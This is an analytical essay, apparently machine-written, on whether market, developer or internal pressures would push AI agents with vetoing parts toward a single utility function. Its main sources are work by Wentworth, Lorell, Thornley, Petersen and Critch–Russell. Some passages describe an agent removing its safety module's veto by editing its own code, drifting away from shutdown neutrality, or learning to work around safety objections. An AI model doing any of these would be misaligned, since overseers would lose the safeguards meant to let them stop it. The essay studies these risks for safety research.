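# At what level competition would select against AI agents whose parts can veto decisions

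## Veto-based agents and the three levels of competition

A veto-based agent is a decision-making system that changes course only if none of its parts objects. Most theory about AI agents instead assumes that the agent gives each option a single score and picks the option with the highest. AI safety researchers are interested in vetoes because a part that can block decisions could, in principle, stop an agent from doing something drastic, such as resisting shutdown. However, such an agent might lose to a more decisive rival.

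Suppose a company wants software to choose its suppliers. One vendor sells an agent with a cost module, a legal module and a safety module, which switches supplier only if all three modules consent. Another vendor sells an agent that gives each offer a score for cost, legal terms and safety and adds them up. The current supplier scores 5 on each. A new supplier scores 9 on cost, 6 on legal terms and 4 on safety. The adding agent switches because the new supplier's total is 19 and the current supplier's is 15. The veto-based agent keeps the current supplier because the new one scores a point lower on safety.

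Over a year the adding agent will switch more often, and if the scores are at all accurate, it will collect gains that the other agent misses. Whether veto-based agents would then disappear depends on where those missed gains have an effect. The vendor's engineers might drop the veto before launch, customers might buy the rival product, or the modules might reach an agreement among themselves. No study has tested the whole question directly, and most of the relevant work addresses related topics, such as the logic of preferences or the error rates of committees.

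### A committee that must agree

The purchasing agent that stays put has *incomplete preferences*, meaning it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) analyzes such an agent with a pizza example. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If it is offered a swap between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it has.

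A committee of two *subagents* (parts of an agent that have their own preferences) reproduces this behaviour exactly. The first subagent wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms, and the second wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni. If we list their utilities in that order, cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1), and a pizza with both toppings is (1, 1). The committee accepts a change only if neither subagent's utility falls. It will therefore move from cheese to any other pizza, but from pepperoni only to both toppings, because switching to mushroom would lower the first subagent's utility from 1 to 0.

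The committee is not indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. An indifferent agent would trade pepperoni for mushroom plus a coin, but the committee refuses as long as its pepperoni member values the topping more than the coin.

Wentworth's general claim covers any preferences over finitely many options that contain no cycles. These preferences can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever the agent would trade A for B. With enough committee members, each given an axis, the options can always be placed in the resulting space so that an arrow runs from A to B if and only if B is no lower on any axis and higher on at least one. The smallest number of axes that works is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is also the size of the smallest committee. For the pizza preferences, it is two, because a single axis would have to put pepperoni above mushroom, below it or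 level with it.

The order dimension for the purchasing agent is three if contracts come in every combination of cost, legal and safety scores. If legal and safety scores always rose and fell together, two axes would be enough, and the smallest committee would have fewer members than the agent has modules.

Nobody can lead such a committee through a money-losing cycle, a series of trades that ends where it began, minus a fee. Every trade the committee accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no member is worse off after any number of trades. Ending with the original pizza and less money would leave whichever member cares about money worse off, so that member would have blocked one of the trades.

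The committee may need infinitely many members if there are infinitely many options. Wentworth did not cover uncertainty and called extending the result to it an open problem, though a reader of the essay pointed to earlier work by the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, which gives a similar representation for preferences over gambles. Wentworth has since changed his mind about what the result implies for competition. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that the members can often do better by contracting to give up some of their vetoes.

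The pizza preferences also do not settle which topping the agent chooses when it has no pizza yet. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) offers an answer, although its subject is the human tendency to favour what one already has. It assumes a few conditions on choice, for instance that an option good enough to draw someone away from her current holding would be her only choice if she already held it. Over finitely many options, a chooser who meets these conditions and already holds something must discard every option that is worse than her current holding on any criterion, then take the one with the highest total among the rest. If she holds nothing, she must take the option with the highest total overall.

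Give the purchasing agent this rule and add another offer, with scores of 6, 6 and 5. With the current supplier in place the agent takes the new offer, worth 17, and passes over the one worth 19. With no supplier yet it takes the one worth 19, exactly as its rival would. So under this rule the two products differ only where there is a status quo to defend, and in a trade made up of one-off purchases competition would have nothing to tell them apart by. (A module that blocks everything below a fixed safety floor is another matter, since it would bind on a first purchase too.)

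### Three meanings of "veto"

Wentworth's committee is a formal description of behaviour. A single neural network with no internal divisions could refuse trades in the same pattern, and the committee would then be only an observer's way of describing it. An engineer could not find the veto and delete it, and it would disappear only if the network's behaviour changed. One reply under *Why Subagents?* conjectures that committee-like behaviour should rarely evolve without committee-like parts, because an evolving system built from subagents can try many arrangements without ever falling into cycles. Nobody in that discussion offers evidence for this.

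A module with a veto is a separate program or model whose refusal stops the action. A developer can remove the module in an afternoon, or can end the veto by turning the refusal into a penalty within a total score.

In a human approval step, a person must confirm an action before it goes ahead. That person is usually not part of the agent, and the customer often decides whether the step stays. Evidence about approval steps helps show how much delay and interruption people will tolerate, but it is of little use in judging whether an agent with blocking modules would keep those modules. Here, "veto-based agent" covers the formal and engineered kinds.

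### What unanimity costs

Suppose an agent has six members, and each approves a given proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If approval must be unanimous, a proposal passes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If a majority of four is enough, it passes with probability of about 98%.

These figures come from a formula that Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used to compare ways of organising a firm. If a committee has *n* members, needs at least *k* approvals, and each member approves with probability *p*, the chance that a project passes is

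h = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) counts the ways to pick j members out of n.

A low pass rate is not by itself a disadvantage, since the blocked proposals may be bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz therefore gave each member two approval probabilities, a higher one for good projects and a lower one for bad. Keep 0.9 for the good and take 0.3, purely for illustration, for the bad:

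| Approvals needed (of six) | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 98.4% | 7.0% |
| Five | 88.6% | 1.1% |
| Six | 53.1% | 0.07% |

The most profitable rule depends on the expected loss from the bad projects on offer divided by the expected gain from the good ones, a ratio Sah and Stiglitz call β. With the numbers above, requiring four approvals is the best of these three rules when β is below about 1.7, requiring five is best when β is between about 1.7 and 35, and unanimity is best when β is higher. If half of all proposals are bad, giving every member a veto is best only when a bad purchase loses more than about 35 times what a good one earns. A module that guards against ruinous contracts may well meet that condition, but one that guards against slightly overpriced printers will not.

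Language models show the same trade-off. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) formed every possible committee from six models and tested them on 492 queries, accepting a query only if all members approved. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also accepted fewer of the right ones. The study scored each committee by the share of right queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as setting β to 1. On that measure, the unanimous rule in the table scores lowest, at 0.53, compared with 0.91 for four approvals. A measure that gave more weight to wrong acceptances could reverse the order.

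Blocking rights look better where members approve too readily. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found fourteen language models far too agreeable as validators. When eight votes decided the outcome, the largest error across six annotated models was 14.8%. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject an output, it fell to 2.8% (after some repair of missing data). Because rejection still required four votes, this result supports a stricter threshold more than it supports a veto for each member.

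This arithmetic assumes that members err independently, and language models do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) cites the same dependence as the reason majority voting fails to make model judges reliable. If six members were identical, a unanimity rule would pass 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, the same as one member would. Vetoes therefore block fewer good proposals when errors are correlated than when they are independent, but they also block fewer bad ones.

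Another mismatch is that the members in Sah and Stiglitz's model share one goal and differ only in judgement, whereas a cost module and a safety module pursue different goals. Some of the modules' refusals come from this conflict, so error rates don't account for them.

Speed also matters, because *decisiveness* means how often and how fast an agent acts on an opportunity instead of staying with the status quo. An agent can save effort by consulting its members one after another and stopping at the first refusal, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies. At the rates above, this takes on average about 4.7 evaluations for a good proposal and 1.4 for a bad one, instead of six each time. But a proposal passes only after six evaluations in a row, and by then a supplier with a better offer elsewhere may have left.

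### Selection and adaptation

Even if vetoes make an agent perform worse, competition will not necessarily remove it. Selection requires that the members of some population vary, that their success depends on how they vary, and that what succeeds is copied to some extent. If veto-based and adding agents each start with half of a market, and the adding kind grows 5% faster every quarter, the veto-based share falls to about a third after fourteen quarters and to about 5% after sixty. Without copying, an agent's success in one year would not affect how many agents like it exist the next, and the shares would stay the same however large the difference in performance.

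Adaptation changes a member of a population while it persists. A company that cancels its veto-based agent and buys the rival is selecting among products, whereas a vendor that ships an update weakening the agent's safety module is adapting its product. The same event can be both. When a vendor builds ten versions and keeps the most profitable, it selects among versions, but its customers see one product that became more decisive. It therefore helps to specify the *level of selection*, the kind of thing whose varying success changes what becomes common.

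### Developers, markets and the agents themselves

When developers choose an architecture, they choose among designs with a safety module that can block decisions, a safety penalty in a total score, or some mixture of the two. Engineers and their managers make the choice, mostly on test results, running costs and complaints. They copy code, training methods and design habits, and other companies copy whatever becomes public. The outcome depends heavily on what the test measures. If it counts finished tasks, every refusal is a failure, even a correct one, and developers can drop the veto before any customer has seen it.

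Markets select among whole products. Customers choose which products to buy and renew, and the winning product spreads through further sales and imitation by rivals. A veto-based agent may therefore lose for reasons unrelated to its vetoes, such as a higher cost or a vendor with a weak sales force. It may also win because the buyer's lawyers like the legal module, an advantage that benchmarks for finished tasks would not measure.

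An agent can reshape itself without competition from a rival product. The variation is in its parts, its policies, or the weight it gives each part. An internal procedure, either a bargain among the subagents or a training process that rewards certain choices, determines which arrangement wins. The agent carries that arrangement into its later decisions, and perhaps into its successors. Much of this is adaptation, but it becomes selection when the agent runs several variants of itself, keeps the better ones and copies them. The contracts that Wentworth and Lorell describe belong at this level when the subagents sign them, but they also allow that a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks) might tune the preferences beforehand. If a designer does so, the change happens at the developers' level.

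Selection pressures at the three levels can conflict. A developer that fears a lawsuit may keep a veto that customers find irritating. Customers may insist on a safety module whose objections the agent has learned to work around.

### Merger, fork and persistence

A veto-based agent under pressure can end up in one of three conditions. The first is a *merger*, in which the subagents give up their vetoes and the agent pursues one *weighted objective*, the sum of the subagents' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed or changing weight. The purchasing agent might give cost a weight of 0.5, safety 0.3 and legal terms 0.2. Safety would still count, but a large enough saving could always outweigh it. Merger is closely related to *completion*, which fills in the agent's missing rankings so that one utility function describes it.

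In a *fork*, the subagents separate into independent agents and divide the resources. The cost module might get 60% of the purchasing budget and the safety module 40%. Each could then spend its share without the other's consent, and the two would have no common objective. Forking suits resources that divide easily, such as a budget, but not a single contract for the company's only data centre.

In *persistence*, agents keep their vetoes. This may be because the vetoes put them at little disadvantage, for instance where bad proposals are common and ruinous, or because a *protective institution* keeps the vetoes in place: a law, contract, audit or company rule that requires a veto or shields its holder from the losses that using it causes. A veto can also persist formally but hardly ever be used, as would happen if a safety module approved almost everything. The validators in *Beyond Consensus*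 did this, so their majority rule caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs.

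## Formal arguments on whether an agent gains by giving up its vetoes

In 2019 Wentworth concluded that an agent with vetoes had no reason to become anything else, because nobody could exploit his committee. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Soares argued that the committee's members could trade vetoes with each other, and would do so until their joint choices fitted a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell wrote the argument out in *Why Not Subagents?* after Elliott Thornley had proposed building agents with incomplete preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. If the argument is right, such agents have a reason to remove the incompleteness that is meant to make them safe. Wentworth and Lorell offer it as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

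### An exchange of vetoes

Their committee has two members, John and David, who must share one pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few offers to swap whatever pizza they have for a randomly chosen one, and either of them can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

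Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* when it prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Here, the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give anchovy the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but give pepperoni a higher number than mushroom.

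An agent can have some gaps in its preferences and still have a utility function. Suppose the committee had no preference between mushroom and anchovy but ranked both above cheese and below pepperoni. Utilities of 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom and anchovy, and 2 for pepperoni would predict every choice, as long as the agent may refuse a swap between options of equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works for any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. They put each option in its own set, merge any two sets with no preference between them, and repeat until no such pair remains. Every option in one set must then rank the same way against every option in another, because an exception would create a strongly incomplete triple. Numbering the sets from worst to best gives the utility function.

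Under the contract, John promises before any offers arrive not to block swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to block swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now has a completion of its preferences, which ranks all five pizzas from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

A plain exchange of promises can favor one member. If the first kind of swap comes up much more often than the second, John will often lose his mushroom pizza to anchovy and get little pepperoni in return. Wentworth and Lorell have the members draw lots when they sign, so that John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the two probabilities so that the committee ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The net effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both members like.

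Suitable probabilities can be found by starting with both at 1. If this makes anchovy more common, David's probability can stay at 1 while John's is lowered until anchovy returns to its old frequency. If it makes anchovy less common, John's can stay at 1 while David's is lowered instead.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude from this that only a utility maximiser is stable. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always sign a contract that is better by its present preferences, and an agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already acts as if it had a utility function. The committee's members may disagree about which of several such contracts to sign, but unless their bargaining broke down, they would give up the dominated arrangement and merge.

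### The gain in numbers

A small example with the same utilities shows how large the gain is. The committee starts with mushroom with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. It then receives one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni.

If both members keep their vetoes, a committee that starts with mushroom accepts pepperoni and refuses anchovy, and one that starts with anchovy keeps it whatever the offer. The table compares this with two contracts:

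| | Both keep their vetoes | Both always waive | John waives with probability 1/3, David always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with mushroom | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ends with pepperoni | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ends with anchovy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| John's expected utility | 2.125 | 2.000 | 2.250 |
| David's expected utility | 1.875 | 2.500 | 2.000 |

The last column is the balanced deal. John's waiver shifts a probability of 1/8 from mushroom to anchovy, David's shifts 1/8 from anchovy to pepperoni, and each member gains 0.125. Without the lottery, John would do worse than with no contract. Other deals also work. If David always waives, both members gain as long as John waives with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. John would prefer a probability near the bottom of that range and David one near the top, so they still have something to bargain over.

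Suppose they see the first pizza before they sign. If it is mushroom, David's waiver can never come into play, and under the balanced terms John would lose 1/6 on average and gain nothing. If it is anchovy, only David's waiver matters, and David would lose 1/2 on average. One of them would refuse in either case, so the deal, like insurance, has to be in place before the members know who will need it.

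The agreement also has to be binding, because one member will regret signing it as soon as the pizza arrives. The same problem arises in a case where knowing the starting topping doesn't stop the members from agreeing. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows that exactly two offers are coming, first to swap mushroom for anchovy and then to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Both members would gain from waiving their vetoes. But once John has allowed the first swap, David has his favourite of the three toppings and would rather block the second.

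If the second swap can never happen, John gets nothing for his waiver. One reader of the essay raised this problem for irreversible choices, such as letting one of two people die. Wentworth agreed that the argument may not hold when there is no chance of the trade that would make up for the loss. A safety module that guards against permanent damage may well have no such trade available.

### Beliefs, changing values and repeated draws

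The members must also roughly agree about the odds. In the example, if both members assign the same probability to starting with mushroom, some contract benefits them both unless that probability is 0 or 1, although the gain is tiny near either end. Suppose instead that John puts the probability at 95% and David puts it at 75%. If David always waives, John will accept a probability of at most about 10.5% for his own waiver, and David will insist on at least 16.7%, so no such contract suits both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that differing beliefs can prevent a contract, but they add that bets or insurance might make one possible, since people who disagree about odds can often find a bet that both like.

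Their other main caveat is that values may change. A mushroom pizza is worth more than its taste if many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for it, but it loses that extra value as time runs out or if there turn out to be few vegetarians. Members would then have to agree on a policy for changing conditions, because a fixed ranking would soon be out of date.

Drawing up a contract may also lower members' payoffs, and if it lowered each member's payoff by more than 0.125, the balanced deal in the example would not be worth signing. A commenter on the essay added that even without this loss, a contract may fail if members have private information. The commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics, which shows that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation may not make every worthwhile trade.

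Another commenter objected that drawing lots only sometimes prevents missed gains. In this commenter's example, offers to swap mushroom for anchovy arrive at an average rate of one, offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni arrive at an average rate of three, and there are no other offers. The commenter calculated that John should always waive his veto and David should waive his with probability 1/3. If one offer of each kind arrives, the committee then gets from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth replied that the contract need not be optimal, since any improvement shows that the vetoes were a dominated arrangement.

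The objection is weaker than it looks in this case. In the other two-thirds of draws, the committee ends up with anchovy, which it does not rank below pepperoni. Its remaining preferences rank anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but not against each other, and a utility function can represent that. With more toppings, however, one draw could leave other strongly incomplete triples, and the members would have to sign again.

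### Whether an undivided agent should want the deal

John and David each have a utility function, so each can calculate an expected gain. But if the committee is only an observer's description of a single system, there are no members to consult, only the system's own rankings, which have gaps. If the starting pizza, the offer and the draw of lots are held fixed, the results with and without the balanced contract differ only when one is anchovy and the other is mushroom or pepperoni, and the agent does not rank anchovy against either. The contract therefore improves the odds overall but never gives the agent a pizza that it prefers to the one it would otherwise have had.

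Philosophers call cases with this structure "opaque sweetening" and disagree about them. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* describes a conflict between two principles. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent likes better. The balanced deal meets this condition because it replaces a 1/8 chance of mushroom with a 1/8 chance of pepperoni. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if the other is guaranteed not to turn out worse, so the agent may rationally keep its vetoes.

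The article defends Stochastic Dominance, which implies that even an undivided agent should want the contract. If the principle is wrong, the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* covers only agents whose parts really have their own utilities, or agents with an outside designer who cares about averages.

### Planning ahead with gaps in place

Thornley's main reply is that John and David miss out because they are short-sighted. Under their veto rule, they compare each offer with the pizza in hand and ignore what may come later, but an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to choose that way. His earlier essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems* suggests a different policy, under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option.

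In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, he extended this into what he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and discards a sequence if another available one has a result at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks freely among the rest.

In the case with two known offers, the agent can first swap mushroom for anchovy and then swap anchovy for pepperoni. Refusing the first offer would leave it with mushroom, which is worse than pepperoni on both utility functions, so the rule excludes refusing. The agent makes the first swap and may then either keep anchovy or swap it for pepperoni. Either way, it avoids mushroom, the dominated result, without deciding whether it prefers anchovy or pepperoni.

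Thornley argues that an agent has no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not it can see the later offer. If it can, it will get the gain by planning, and if it can't, it won't know that it has missed anything.

Wentworth answered that foresight is not enough, because real agents seldom know which trades will be available. When the anchovy offer arrives, the agent can't be sure that a pepperoni offer will follow. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the swap as a gamble. Suppose a pepperoni offer will follow with probability 0.4, and the agent would accept it. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then has an expected value of 1.8 for John, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom, and 2.6 for David, compared with 1. Neither choice is better for both, so the agent may do either. If the probability is 0.5 or more, John no longer expects to lose from the swap, and the rule requires the agent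 to make it.

The Caprice Rule lets an agent keep incomplete preferences, but it does not preserve each part's veto over single steps. An agent that follows the rule will swap mushroom for anchovy even though one of its parts objects to that step. In the worked example, an agent that can draw lots and plans before it sees the first pizza has to give up the arrangement in which both vetoes are kept, because the balanced deal is better for both David and John. But the rule also permits a plan that is worse for one of them overall. If David always waives his veto and John never does, David ends up 0.125 worse off than if both had kept their vetoes. A rule that required every part to consent to the plan as a whole would protect him, and is closer to what an engineer would want from a safety module.

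### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this kind of reply with proofs. Its choice rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent discards every option it likes less than some other option, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.

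Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Bradley's rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are still acceptable under Bradley's rule. It drops any that it liked less, at an earlier point, than another plan in this group, and picks any of the rest.

An agent that follows the rule is *invulnerable*, meaning that its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never passes up a sure gain. Petersen proves this for agents that know which choices are coming and for agents that know only the probabilities. In the second case, the proof for agents that re-plan at every step requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof for agents that reason backwards from the end doesn't need this condition. Without the tie-breaker, agents that reason backwards with Bradley's rule can still miss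 sure gains.

An invulnerable agent might still come to act as if its gaps had closed, a worry Petersen calls "trammelling". He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but both plans were open to it at the start. So he argues that an agent that knows its possible choices, or their probabilities, does not lose its gaps by following a plan.

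He gives a formal result for cases where the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the rule always leaves at least as many options open as there are classes, meaning that it never requires the agent to pick one of them over another. The result does not cover cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events.

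In the discussion below the article, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that an agent that picks anchovy from a menu today may pick pepperoni from the same menu tomorrow, so we cannot infer that it prefers anchovy. We also cannot treat the two as tied, because a slightly better anchovy pizza would then always beat pepperoni, and for this agent it does not.

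Petersen seems right about the agent's preferences, but we can infer little from his theorems about how well it would do in a market. They guarantee that the agent will not miss sure gains by its own ranking, but its customers may have a different ranking. The purchasing agent could follow the rule perfectly and still lose a customer who cares mainly about cost.

The rule also gives an agent no reason to keep its gaps. Wentworth pointed out that in Thornley's counterexamples the agent is indifferent to completing its preferences, and Thornley concedes that this is a problem. An agent that prefers x to y will normally resist a change that would make it choose y, but an agent with a gap between x and y loses nothing, by its present preferences, if it comes to prefer x.

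He has suggested two possible remedies. One is an argument by Tim L. Williamson that closing a gap would lead the agent to make other choices that look bad from its present point of view, though the short version had not convinced Thornley. The other is to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences. Without a remedy like these, the agent could lose its vetoes through drift, even without competition from rivals.

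### Why parties leave contracts incomplete

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if the contract argument held widely, somebody could make money by arranging such contracts for a share of the gains. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser, so either a lot of profit remains uncollected or something prevents the contracts.

*More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) describes a possible reason to leave a gap in a contract. In its model, a buyer and a seller agree to trade a basic product, and in some circumstances the buyer will also need an extra part. They can write a clause that covers some of these circumstances, or leave the part out of the contract and renegotiate when the need arises. Writing the clause costs nothing, but each side will cite it in its own favour as a precedent in circumstances it doesn't cover. A side that gets less than it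 feels entitled to then performs grudgingly, which hurts the other side.

In a version of their numerical example, the clause sets a price of 8 for the part in two circumstances that a contract cannot tell apart. In the first, the part costs 6 to make and is worth 10 to the buyer. In the second, it costs 9 and is worth 13. In a third circumstance, which the clause does not cover, the part costs 40 and is worth 50. Both sides believe in splitting gains evenly, so without the clause they would agree on 45 in the third circumstance. With the clause, the seller can argue from the first circumstance, where the price is 2 above cost. She adds 3, which is half of the extra gain, and arrives at 45. The buyer makes the same calculation from the second circumstance, where the price is 1 below cost, and arrives at 42. No other price in the clause would narrow this gap of 3.

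Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart prove that the contract without the clause is better if the two sides have similar enough ideas of a fair split. If each feels entitled to nearly the whole gain, renegotiation will go about as badly as it can in any case, and the clause is worth having for the circumstances it covers. The clause is also better if those circumstances are nearly identical, since the two sides then have no conflicting precedents to choose from. (This last result needs an extra condition if the gains in the covered circumstances are larger than those outside.)

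A clause that let the cost module overrule the safety module in one kind of purchase could cause similar trouble in other purchases. Modules with similar ideas of fairness might then do better to keep their vetoes and decide each case separately. But the model is about people who resent an unfavourable price, and software modules need not resent anything. Its buyer and seller also make every worthwhile trade, because they can pay each other. If modules could compensate each other in the same way, they would approve any purchase whose total gain was positive, and would keep their vetoes without ever using them to block a worthwhile purchase. The model therefore gives much more reason to expect modules to merge without a written agreement than to expect agents that turn down good offers.

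### Who has to notice the gain

In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency and offer two ways to resolve it. The members could look ahead in both roles, or a designer or training process could do the planning for them. The same gain can therefore exist at several levels of selection, but a different party or process has to obtain it at each level.

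The designer is much better placed than the members to make this deal. Suppose a designer ships 1,000 copies of the pizza committee, of which 750 will start with mushroom and 250 with anchovy. If the members of each copy can see their own pizza, they will not sign. But the designer decides before any copy starts, while the uncertainty the deal depends on still exists. By building in the balanced waivers, it can expect 500 copies to end up with pepperoni, up from 375, and 250 with mushroom, down from 375. It also doesn't need a binding contract, because it can write the waivers into the code.

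Thornley doubts that a designer can always find such an improvement. In his example, an agent first chooses between two unranked options, say a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza. Two futures are equally likely. In one, an agent that chose anchovy can swap it for an improved mushroom pizza, and in the other, an agent that chose mushroom can swap it for an improved anchovy pizza. Whichever topping the designer favours at the first step, the agent misses an improvement half the time.

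This is true of the first step, but the designer can also tell the agent to accept the later swap, which a veto rule would block. If the agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin, it now ends with each of the four pizzas a quarter of the time, instead of plain mushroom half the time and plain anchovy half the time. This is a clear gain for the designer, because half of the plain pizzas of each kind have in effect become improved ones.

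Thornley makes a stronger point, which is that designers have their own aims. A gain as judged by the agent's present preferences matters to a developer only if the developer shares those preferences. A developer who wants an agent that accepts shutdown may decide that keeping the gaps in its preferences is worth forgoing that gain, and Thornley thinks developers should deliberately design agents with incomplete preferences.

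A training process has no such aims and doesn't need to understand the contract. It will favour waivers if they raise the reward across many training episodes, but not if the reward counts only what one member cares about and waivers make that member worse off. Thornley acknowledges that this kind of training might make gaps hard to preserve.

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss customers, who would find the gain hard to see. In the worked example, the contract makes no single purchase better for both members, so a buyer who compared the two products case by case might never notice an improvement. She would need figures from many purchases and would have to care about both members' criteria.

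An agent that notices for itself that it would gain by giving up its vetoes must still be able to act on this. Thornley raised this difficulty while discussing agents that make other agents, in connection with his 2025 proposal *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. The agents in that proposal are neutral about when they are shut down, meaning they will not sacrifice anything to make an earlier shutdown less likely. Such an agent can copy itself exactly by copying a long list of parameters, and the copies will be neutral too.

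To make an equally capable version that is no longer neutral, the agent would have to find the right changes to those parameters, which would probably mean setting up a training process. The agent would then face its own alignment problem, because it could not be sure that the new version would share its preferences. Thornley adds that developers could watch for such attempts, and that a neutral agent would not go to extra trouble to hide them.

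The same difficulty applies to an agent that wants to alter its own preferences, if those preferences are spread through the parameters of a neural network. The difficulty would shrink if agents became good at training models reliably. It hardly applies to the purchasing agent with three separate modules. If that agent can edit its own settings, it can turn the safety module's refusal into a penalty by changing a line of code.

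## Formal arguments on merger, fork and lasting coalition

The contracts that Wentworth and Lorell describe waive vetoes over particular kinds of trade. Parts that could bargain over the agent's whole structure could also replace all their vetoes with one weighted objective, agree on another procedure for sharing decisions, or separate. Most theorems about these options concern people or countries that build a machine together. They also apply to the parts of a single agent if each part has its own utility function and beliefs, but nobody has shown that the modules of a real AI system meet that condition.

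### Merger when the parts agree about the odds

The best-known argument for merger comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a version of his theorem for a machine with two owners. An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative would benefit one owner without harming another. Suppose that each owner cares about expected utility, that both assign the same probabilities to events, and that the machine can choose a policy by lot before it starts. Then any Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

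w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the owners' utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, never negative and add up to 1. The result extends to more owners.

In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the two owners' expected utilities. The machine can choose randomly between any two policies, so every point on the line segment between them is also available, which makes the region of available points convex. At any point on the region's outer edge, called the *Pareto frontier*, a straight line can therefore touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

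A committee that misses gains because of its vetoes is inside the Pareto frontier. If its members bargain until no gains are left, it will act as if it had a weighted objective. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal.

John and David's pizza committee shows how little room there may be for a merger that benefits both members. The committee starts with mushroom or anchovy and receives one offer of anchovy or pepperoni. With equal weights, the merged agent scores mushroom at 1.5, anchovy at 2 and pepperoni at 2.5, so it always accepts a higher-scoring topping. John's expected score is then 2.0, less than the 2.125 he gets with vetoes, and he does no better at any other weight below 2/3. If his weight is above 2/3, the agent never swaps mushroom for anchovy, and David's expected score is 1.75, less than the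 1.875 he gets with vetoes. Mushroom and anchovy tie only when John's weight is exactly 2/3, and the agent can then choose between them at random in a way that benefits both members.

### Merger when they disagree

Harsanyi's fixed weights are not enough when the parties have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

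If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. No fixed pair of weights can produce this policy. With fixed weights, the robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives her everything if it is higher, whatever the colour. Even at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie, either Alice or Bob gets at most 20.

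Critch and Russell's main theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy for such cases. At each step, the machine must choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability, under the first party's original beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility this party would now expect from the action under its own beliefs. The second party's terms are defined in the same way. The party that has predicted events better therefore gains effective weight relative to the other.

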